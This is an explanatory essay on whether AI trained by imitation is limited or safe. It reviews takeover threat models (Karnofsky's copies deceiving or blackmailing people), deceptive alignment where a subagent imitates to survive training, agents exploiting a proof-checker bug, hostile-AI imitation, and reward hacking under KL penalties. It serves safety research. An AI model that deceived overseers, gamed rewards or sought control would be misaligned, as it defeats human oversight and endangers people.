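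In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their leading example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or heart rate for a health agent. If a person scores an action before anyone has seen its effects, the agent cannot find strategies that the person fails to appreciate.

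They extend the argument to reasoning. An agent that had learned to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, either agent would have had to make predictions and run experiments that showed those predictions were wrong. An agent trained on today's texts likewise inherits the mistakes in them.

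The claim that data are running out is weaker than the claim that data put a ceiling on performance, because a fixed stock of text can still yield more, as the BrainBench results suggest. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) also criticizes training's dependence on finite human data, but shows that a model can improve its own pretraining performance by generating new text from a fixed stock, without a stronger model to copy.

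Learning from reward also requires a way to score each attempt. A proof checker can do this in moments with very few resources. Amin and colleagues needed a person to judge every attempt at folding a shirt, and many valuable things, such as a good essay or a wise policy, have no quick test. Silver and Sutton's strongest examples come from fields where results are easy to check. AlphaProof also started from human proofs, so it is better evidence for using reward after imitation than for using reward instead of imitation.

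### Learning from rewards without further training

All the methods so far change the network's weights. A model can also learn about a task from rewards in its context, the recent history it reads before it acts, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind built such a model in 2022 with a method called Algorithm Distillation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its progress from beginner to expert. They then trained a transformer by plain imitation to predict each action from everything that came before it, including earlier episodes and their rewards. The recorded actions get better in later episodes, so to predict them well, the model has to learn how behaviour improves with experience.

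One test environment was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, where the agent sees only its own position and has to find an unmarked goal. The goal is in a different place in each task. When the goal was in a new place, the trained model searched during its first episodes and later went straight there. A model trained only on expert runs failed, because experts already know where the goal is and never search. When the researchers left some intermediate episodes out of the training records, so that progress looked faster, the model learned new tasks in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied.

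This fits the proof about perfect imitators if the learning algorithm counts as the demonstrator. The model copies a way of improving, so it can reach a high score on a task for which it has no demonstrations. It learned faster than its demonstrator.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Jonathan Lee and colleagues described in 2023, makes the mathematics clearer. Its training examples pair a record of some attempts at a task with the best action for that task, which the researchers know because they designed it. Suppose there are two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and in half of the tasks the good one is on the left. A record in which the left machine paid out once comes from a task with a good left machine 80% of the time, since

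$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

In 80% of the examples with that record, the correct label is therefore "left", so a perfect imitator learns to choose left 80% of the time. After two payouts in a row from the left machine, it chooses left 94% of the time. This is posterior sampling, a well-studied strategy from the 1930s in which an agent chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Lee and colleagues proved that this holds in general for a model that fits its training data perfectly. The model explores when it has little evidence and explores less as evidence builds up, although nobody trained it to explore.

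The imitator does not beat the demonstrator here. The demonstrator who provides the labels always knows which machine is better and would win 80% of the time. The imitator wins 50% of the time on its first pull and about 61% on its second, then approaches 80%. It closes the gap by using rewards to infer which machine is better, which the demonstrator knew from the start.

Sam Marks argued on LessWrong in 2022 that what Algorithm Distillation had learned should not be described as reinforcement learning. In tasks as simple as the dark room, a model can do well with a fixed recipe, such as wandering until it finds the reward and then going back there. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested ordinary language models on choices like the slot machines. Most failed to explore reliably, and the one setup that did well used GPT-4 with a particular prompt and a ready-made summary of past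 results. In-context learning from reward therefore seems to depend on training data that contain it, rather than emerging from text prediction alone.

In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a version on real robots. They added a memory of past actions, rewards and episode endings to existing vision-language-action models. They needed records of a robot improving, which they made in several ways. In simulation, they saved a model's attempts during reward training. On a real arm, a person took over none of each episode at first, then a third, then two-thirds, and finally all of it.

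On six simulated tasks from its training data, the model's average success rate rose from 48.6% to 66.2%. On six new tasks it rose from 53.3% to 60.6%, about the same as the 60.8% for a method that changes the weights. Another method, which was given the history without rewards, reached 58.6% on the new tasks, so remembering recent events, regardless of reward, may account for much of the gain there.

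The real arm had to put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. The table gives success rates over 15 runs for each fruit. The memory carried over from one episode to the next.

| Fruit | Original model | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfruit | 40.0% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Apple | 46.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Grape | 53.3% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |

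The gain on the starfruit is four successes in 15 runs, which could be due to chance. Later episodes in the training records are better because a person did more of the work, so the model could also have learned that later episodes go better without learning anything from the rewards. Another experiment provides evidence against this explanation. The robot had to put a power adapter on "the plate" when there were two plates, and only the reward indicated the correct one. Its success rate rose after the first episode, once it had received a reward.

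### Where complete systems stand

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, compared them with skilled people in a November 2026 report. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimization tasks.

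Like the Erdős disproof, these results do not show what imitation achieves alone, because the developers also trained the systems on rewards, and the systems use tools and long chains of written reasoning. To measure what imitation alone contributed, a developer would have to test the version of the model from before reward training on the same tasks. Developers rarely publish such scores. One of the few is R1-Zero's 15.6% before reward training, which was far below its score afterward.

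## Whether limited ability would mean limited danger

The inference from the limit claim to limited danger has three premises.

1. An agent trained by imitation cannot perform better than its demonstrators.
2. An agent that performs no better than its demonstrators cannot cause a catastrophe.
3. The agent stays an imitator, because nobody trains it further in some other way.

If all three are true, the agent is safe because it is weak. A separate argument is that an agent that imitates people is safe because it is human-like, no matter how capable it becomes.

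### The limit on ability

Imitators can sometimes beat their demonstrators. For example, chess networks sampled at low temperature have beaten the strongest players they learned from. The claim that imitators rarely get far ahead fits the evidence better than the claim that they never get ahead, but it is less reassuring. To rule out a catastrophe, the limit would have to hold for every dangerous skill, because one exception could be enough to cause it. The limit would also have to hold for combinations of skills, because a model that learns from many demonstrators can have a dangerous mix that no single demonstrator has.

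*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety planning on the assumption that AI will not stop improving at human level, and gives three reasons for this assumption.

- AI is already far better than people at some tasks. The best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. The program's expected score against that player would be about 99%.
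- AI systems are becoming more general, so Shah and colleagues expect superhuman ability to spread to more tasks.
- They looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best people and did not find one. They describe this evidence as somewhat anecdotal.

These reasons apply to current methods as a whole, not just imitation. They suggest that a limit on what imitation can achieve would not limit AI in general, which matters if developers later use other methods.

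### Speed and numbers

An AI system with human-level ability could be dangerous even though none of the billions of people with that ability has ended civilization, because the system can run faster than a person and its owner can copy it. Shah and colleagues note that automating today's human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could already produce results beyond what people accomplish.

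Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the argument in detail in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He supposes that a company trains a system that can do almost anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. For example, suppose training took 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Running one copy for a year then takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so the computing that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year.

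Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI system, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

Karnofsky argues that switching the servers off might not stop the copies, because they could recruit, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. He also argues that having AI spread among many companies and governments, so that no single system could defeat the rest, would not help if the systems coordinated against people.

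Amodei's more recent *The Adolescence of Technology* gives similar numbers. He writes that the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, which matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. He expects each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software may hold it back. At ten times human speed, a million copies would do as much thinking as ten million people who never slept.

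In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that systems trained on human writing cannot form concepts that people lack, which could keep any single system near human level. They argue that large groups of copies could still go far beyond that level, because every copy can start with the same memories and share what it learns. They cite an estimate that keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with enough computers could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours.

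The best replies question whether so many copies would be useful. According to *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, it is unclear whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or whether so many would be useful outside a few sectors. Genewein and colleagues add that larger groups spend more effort on coordination, and that artificial researchers still have to wait for physical experiments. These are good reasons to expect a slower and smaller effect, but the copies could still be dangerous. The response to Karnofsky treats a takeover as plausible even without such large numbers.

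Karnofsky also asks readers to suppose that the AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so for later. His argument therefore shows that human-level systems could cause a catastrophe, not that they are likely to.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study that offers some evidence about whether groups of AI agents coordinate in harmful ways. The agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. But several other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The study involved a simulated conference and not a bid for power, but it suggests that agents may not all join in bad behaviour and may not reliably prevent it either.

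A catastrophe could also happen without an AI system turning against people. Shah and colleagues treat misuse, in which a user tells the system to cause harm, as a separate risk. A system trained to imitate experts could give expert help to people who could never have hired an expert. Low ability can also make accidents more likely. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They list greater ability as one remedy for such mistakes, though they think accidents are much less likely than misuse to cause severe harm.

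*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes deliberately restricting a system's computing power and memory so that it does not exceed human abilities by several orders of magnitude. This would reduce each copy's speed advantage but would not limit the number of copies.

### Safe because human-like

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, argues that imitators are safe for a different reason. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. If an advanced system trained to imitate humans seized control and then let humanity die out, it would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that nobody could distinguish from a person's, and so away from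 this outcome.

The argument that imitation is safe is about what an imitator does with its ability, so it does not depend on the claim that imitators cannot exceed their demonstrators. A model could know more than any person and predict the results of experiments better than scientists do, but it would still be a poor imitation of a person if it took over the world. Better prediction strengthens the argument, because a better predictor makes fewer mistakes that no human would make. An agent that is safe only because it is weak, however, becomes less safe with each gain in ability.

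The argument is also a partial reply to Karnofsky's. He treats the copies as dangerous because he assumes that they want to overthrow humanity, and a good imitation of an ordinary person would not want to. But no demonstration shows how a person would behave as one of several hundred million fast copies, so the imitator would have to generalize.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that its case for safety still depends on imitators being weak. The critic said that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to, so history does not show what people would do with that much power. The critic would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, assuming they could get and spend it. A defender of the paper replied that extra wealth matters less the more a person already has, and that people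 usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would not seize it suddenly. The critic agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because imitators would not become powerful enough to be dangerous.

This objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Many people might accept a great deal of power over others, but very few would want everyone dead, including their own families. Cohen and Hutter set out to rule out extinction, so the objection leaves their main conclusion intact. That conclusion gives much less assurance against an imitator that behaves like a fraudster or a dictator, since some humans behave that way.

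### A predictor that seeks control to predict better

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could cause human extinction. Most involve a subagent, a goal-directed process inside the network that takes over its behaviour.

One of these arguments, which they call the Attention Director Argument, comes from a 2008 post by Yudkowsky. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and what to think about next, and these choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so, on this argument, the part of the model that directs attention will try to gain that control.

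Cohen and Hutter first note that predicting the next action is a very short-term goal, and that the case for seeking control is most plausible for long-term goals. Their main reply is that the subagent is likely to settle on a simple view of its own actions, in which its choices affect only the calculation it is part of until that calculation produces an output. A more complicated view, in which its choices change a computer on Earth and through it the rest of the world, fits everything that has happened so far equally well, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it finishes. A subagent that holds the simple view has no reason to look for ways to affect the world.

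One possible answer is that a model that predicts people well must already contain a description of Earth, including the computer it runs on, so the complicated view requires nothing more. Cohen and Hutter reply that this description is not enough. To choose between actions, the subagent must predict what would follow from each of them, including the ones it never takes, and a description of Earth covers only the action it does take. It would need an additional rule that connects each possible choice to a change in one particular machine, which makes the complicated view more complicated.

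The reply works best for a model that only predicts recorded actions, because nothing that happens after the prediction can improve its score. It is weaker for an agent that acts in the world and continues to train on the results, because such an agent gains from modelling the effects of its outputs. The reply also depends on neural networks strongly favouring simpler explanations, which Cohen and Hutter assume but do not test.

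### A subagent that imitates in order to survive training

The Deceptive Alignment Argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A network could predict people by simulating what a person would do and outputting that. But it could also contain a subagent that has its own goal and understands that training will change its parameters if it predicts badly. This subagent would imitate people well throughout training to protect itself, then pursue its own goal after developers released the model. Both networks make the same predictions in training, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues argue only that this might happen.

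Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation, although Hubinger has said that the argument applies to any kind of training. They then give two replies.

The first is about the beliefs the subagent would need. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that the world will continue after the current calculation, and that some future version of the network is still "it". None of these beliefs would help it predict what a person does next, so there is little reason to expect training to produce them.

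The second reply is that training would tend to remove the subagent. To imitate people, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time. Cohen and Hutter point out that this takes no intelligence, so training would tend to replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" and use its parameters for something that improves prediction. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs, then gradually gets worse at songs if it stops training on them.

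The strength of this second reply depends on how much the network still has to learn. Suppose the charging robot already predicts, correctly, that the operator turns left 80% of the time. Training on each recorded left turn raises its tendency to turn left in proportion to 0.2, and training on each right turn lowers it in proportion to 0.8. Over eight left turns and two right turns, these changes cancel. Training would therefore put no steady pressure on a perfect predictor to remove a subagent, though the individual changes could still disturb it. Real models are never perfect, so some pressure remains, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to remove a subagent.

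Cohen and Hutter are cautious about this reply as well, because it depends on the network's architecture and nobody knows what future AI will look like. For example, if one set of parameters both imitates people and runs the subagent, the case for its removal becomes more complicated. They are much more confident in arguments that hold for any architecture, such as their basic argument about poor imitation.

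### Demonstrators that are not human

The argument that an imitator is safe because it is human-like applies only if its demonstrators are human. Most of Gato's demonstrators were reinforcement-learning agents. An agent trained on reward does whatever earns reward, whether or not a person would do it. If such an agent had learned to seize control, a good imitator of it would seize control too. Gato is harmless because its demonstrators had only the limited abilities needed to play games, stack blocks and do similar tasks, not because they behaved like humans.

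Other systems fall outside the argument for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues describe DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned by prediction from large numbers of simulated agents, using the same kind of loss as an imitator. Researchers chose which simulated behaviour to include in the training data and repeated the process to improve the agent. The student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions also had a demonstrator that had learned from rewards.

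Even developers who want to may find it difficult to train a model that imitates only people. Genewein and colleagues note that AI is producing more and more text, images and video, and that developers can train new models on what earlier ones produced. A model trained on recent internet text therefore partly imitates other AI systems.

### Whether developers would settle for an imitator

The remaining premise is that the agent is trained only by imitation. This is already untrue of leading systems, because their developers add reinforcement fine-tuning, which has made some systems better than any person at particular tasks. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers will always have a strong reason to add it, because training by imitation alone limits ability too much.

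Byrnes made this case in 2025 in a discussion with Cole Wyeth, a researcher who had proposed a way for a person to take advice safely from a slightly smarter AI system. The proposal assumed that pure imitation is probably safe. Byrnes accepted that imitation can capture a snapshot of what a person knows and does, but doubted that it could capture how a person learns and works things out over weeks and months. He considers learning in context, with fixed weights, a poor substitute for this kind of learning.

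If he is right, developers who want an AI system that makes new discoveries will have to add some other way of learning. The system will then be only partly an imitator, and the argument that imitators are safe will no longer apply to it. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If its developers then train it to maximize the score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

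Wyeth replied that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. He wanted to keep the same objective and improve the methods, rather than combine imitation with a different kind of training. The better methods would imitate people faithfully over longer periods, including the way they learn. He conceded that current methods are not faithful enough for his proposal.

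Byrnes proposed a test of the disagreement using AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns chess by playing against itself. Researchers would record its progress from beginner to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500, and train a transformer on those records. They would then fix the transformer's weights and see whether it could continue improving to 3500, far beyond any human. Byrnes was sure it could not. Wyeth at first agreed, but later said that a future imitator could do it if it had the same simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

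Branwen, who also took part, thought Byrnes overrated how hard it is to get a language model to search. He described how a model could write out about 200 Go positions in its context, estimate the value of each, look ahead and correct the estimates. But Branwen's version also updated the model's weights as it played. Byrnes did not object to the method, because he was arguing that some system has to update the weights.

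Algorithm Distillation gives Wyeth some support, since a transformer trained only by imitation learned how an agent improves and then improved on new tasks. But those tasks were simple and closely resembled the ones in its training data. The transformer also did not have to exceed the highest level of performance in that data, as the chess test requires. Nobody in the discussion reported running that test, so whether imitation can capture long-term learning remains open.

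Byrnes thinks the most dangerous systems will not be imitators. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that today's language models get their competence largely from imitation, while human brains get theirs entirely from reinforcement learning. He expects a future kind of AI that resembles brains in this respect. On that view, imitators could be both limited and safe without making AI as a whole much safer. Wyeth sees no fundamental reason why faithful imitation could not come first, but he accepts that other language models might begin to improve themselves before it becomes feasible.

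## What happens to safety when an imitator is pushed past its data

The argument that an imitator is safe because it is human-like applies to an agent that takes each action about as often as its demonstrators did. Any method that makes an imitator outperform its demonstrators also makes it take some actions more often than they did. If developers can limit that increase, they can also limit how much more harm the agent does than the people it copies.

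### Choosing from the top of a human-like distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between copying people and maximizing a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take each. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates. As *q* shrinks, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

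The compromise is useful because scores don't capture everything people want from an agent. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions an agent that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Human players would rarely do that, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

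Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the demonstrators take action *a*. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides each probability in it by *q* and sets the rest to zero. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as common. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the demonstrators' expected harm. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action falls in the top fraction. If harm is unrelated to the score, the expected harm does not change.

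Best-of-*n* sampling, a common method with language models, obeys the same kind of bound. The model produces *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it appears among the *n* samples, and the probability of that is at most *n* times its original probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers have the same score:

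$$\pi^{(n)}(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n \le n\,D(a)$$

Here *F*(*a*) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than *a*, and *F*⁻(*a*) is the probability that it scores lower. They differ by *D*(*a*), and raising both to the power *n* multiplies the difference by at most *n*.

A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% and best-of-100 sampling can each multiply harm by up to 100, but the quantilizer's choice outranks a random sample about 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 99% for best-of-100. This fits a result of Taylor's, summarized in *When to use quantilization*, that no strategy scores higher than quantilization under the same limit on how much more common any action can become.

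Suppose an imitator does something harmful once in a million actions, and each action is independent of the others. The table shows the worst case over 10,000 actions.

| | Plain imitation | *q* = 10% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate per action, at most | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harmful actions | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 1% | 10% | 63% |

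To keep the chance at 1% with a *q* of 1%, the developer would need an imitator that does harm only once in 100 million actions.

### Where the bound gives no comfort

An imitator's harm rate is hard to measure and varies between situations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by multiple orders of magnitude. If the harm rate is one in a million on average but one in 10,000 for a particular wording, a quantilizer with a *q* of 1% could give harmful answers to that wording up to 1% of the time.

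The table also assumes that a single action causes the harm. Suppose instead that causing the harm takes three particular actions in a row, and that people take each of them 1% of the time. People take all three about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately could take all three every time, because each might be the only action in its top 1%. The harm would then be a million times as common, instead of 100 times. *Explained simply quantilizers* warns of this for an agent that chooses its stock trades separately each day, and MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

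Ranking complete plans restores the factor of 100, but the agent then has to produce about 100 of them to choose one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that this extra computation probably makes the method uncompetitive with using a larger model that has trained for longer.

The bound also assumes that an action can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. Suppose that once in a million actions people do unnoticed harm worth a million points, and equally often they do unnoticed good of the same size, so their hidden effects average zero. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% that keeps the harmful action and drops the good one loses an average of 100 points per action. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that unlimited effects in both directions are the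 right assumption for a fully general, autonomous agent, since its actions can have complicated effects far into the future.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores differed from what the designer wanted. A car earned points for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish, a hopping robot earned them for leaning forward, and a pinball player could earn them by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only on the score exploited it in all three tasks. The quantilizers, which imitated the best-scoring demonstrations, did better on the intended goal.

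The quantilizers did not reliably beat a clone of all the demonstrations, however. The quantilizer with a *q* of 1% did much better than the clone on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone on the car and pinball. Of the three tasks, the theory gives a guarantee only for pinball. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a sample of good runs only approximates one.

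Stronger selection can also reduce quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of best-of-*n* sampling on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, rises and then falls as *n* grows. More samples make it more likely that a wrong answer gets a high score from an imperfect scoring model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this decline is inevitable.

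### When the best explanation is an AI author

A similar bound holds for return conditioning if the requested result occurs in the data. If 1% of runs achieved it, a perfect model makes any action at most 100 times as common as in the data, because Bayes' rule divides by that 1%. The factor grows as the result gets rarer, and there is no bound for a result that no run achieved.

Asking an imitator for superhuman work also risks making it imitate a machine instead of a person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor that infers what kind of world would have produced the text in its prompt. Its example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer, so a good predictor would continue it by imitating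 a computer.

The same inference can apply to research. Suppose a model estimates that one paper in 1,000 comes from an advanced AI system, and that one in ten of the AI papers meets the user's standard, compared with one in a million human papers. Out of a billion papers, about 100,000 by AI and 1,000 by people would meet the standard. The model would therefore attribute the requested paper to an AI 99% of the time, although it expects almost all papers to be by people.

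If the model predicts that some advanced AI systems will be hostile, it may write what a hostile system would write, such as a plausible safety plan with a hidden flaw. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous even if the model is not superintelligent. It would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. The model could do this even if its training data contained no work by a hostile system, since it only has to assign some probability to such a system existing.

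Hubinger and colleagues have only modest direct evidence. GPT-3.5 ended a short essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI had written it. OpenAI had trained this version further after imitation, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

They consider several remedies, each with a limit.

- **Describe a world with little AI.** A prompt could describe a disaster that destroyed chip factories, so that people are the likelier authors. But the model may already think it possible that a hostile AI exists and could fake whatever the prompt describes. If the described events are less probable than that, the prompt makes the hostile AI the likelier explanation.
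- **Train only on old text.** A model like the one trained on writing from before 1931 has much less reason to expect an AI author. It also has far less data, and it knows nothing of later science.
- **Remove AI-written text from the data.** The model might learn never to predict an AI author, but a few missed documents would undermine the lesson. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted.
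- **Ask for many small pieces of work.** A year of research by people is more plausible than a century of it. But if each request independently has a 1% chance of producing a hostile AI's answer, a developer should expect one in about 100 requests. Feeding the answers back into the model would make the whole sequence less plausible again.
- **Accept only proofs that a computer can check.** A hostile author would find it harder to hide a flaw, but most useful work does not take the form of a proof.

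Hubinger and colleagues also advise developers not to ask for more than a model can do. They suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve. The Decision Transformer's score on Qbert did not change significantly when its researchers raised the target return. If a language model behaved similarly, a more ambitious prompt would not improve its answers but would make it more likely to imitate an AI. Even with these remedies, Hubinger and colleagues expect careful prompting to stop being safe for work beyond what any conceivable human society could produce.

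*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing what the model predicts. Before training, software would turn most sources into statements that someone made a claim, and reserve plain factual statements for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. A user would then ask how probable a hypothesis is, rather than what an expert would write, so there would be no author to imitate. Separate code would withhold an answer if the model predicted too great a risk of harm from releasing it.

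Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of this kind, given assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. They state what the conversion software must do but give no algorithm for it. Their guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse the predictor.

### Why staying close to an imitator may fail

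Reinforcement fine-tuning puts no limit of its own on how common an action can become. Developers often add one by penalizing the agent for moving away from the imitator it started as, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. The usual measure of distance for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent *π* and an imitator *β* it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

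With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always does what the imitator does 1% of the time is 4.6 nats away from it, and one that always does what the imitator does one time in a million is 13.8 nats away.

The KL divergence is an average, so limiting it gives weaker protection than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% is 4.6 nats from its starting distribution and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in 10,000. Another agent, also 4.6 nats away, could cause that harm 38% of the time and behave normally otherwise.

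*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more basic problem. Michael Cohen and Hutter argue elsewhere that a pure imitator is probably safe, but this paper concerns an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to an imitator. If a person would never take some action, an agent at any finite KL divergence from that person would never take it either. But engineers can measure only the agent's divergence from the imitator. If the imitator gives the action a probability of one in 1,000, its average training loss is only 0.001 nats higher than a perfect imitator's, yet the agent can take the action every time with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator.

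The problem is worst in new situations, where the data do not show what the person would do. Suppose some event has never happened, and two hypotheses fit all the data so far equally well.

1. The person always behaves as usual.
2. The person behaves as usual until the event happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. It cannot rule out the hypothesis that people behave as demonstrated until some event absent from the data, and then maximize reward. If that extra rule takes 20 bits to write, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the one without it. Once the event happens, an agent penalized for diverging from the imitator can switch to maximizing reward with a KL divergence of about 14 nats, even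 if no person would ever behave that way.

In the paper's first theorem, the penalty for the switch depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, and on one further number, but not on the amount of training data. More data help only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, and they point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The switch is dangerous if the highest rewards come from behaviour that nobody wants, such as taking control of the reward signal.

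One experiment tested part of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent could diverge from the imitator by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

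An empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The agent used most of those nats at the start, because once a conversation contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used almost the whole budget moving towards silence and only partly succeeded.

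Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of conversations. It preferred plain Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and it preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82% of the time. When the same total budget was spread over longer conversations, silences stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should limit the total distance over a conversation, not the distance per token.

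A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt any behaviour that the imitator gives a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations with real teachers would consist of repeated silence, though this is a guess. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that no computer can run. The experiment is evidence that the weakness exists in a real model, but not that it leads to catastrophe.

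One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates gives it. If three hypotheses give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true description of the imitated person is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator is within that distance of the person. The agent needs help less often over time, but it may be unable to act when nobody is available. The limit on inhuman behaviour may also rule out some superhuman achievements.

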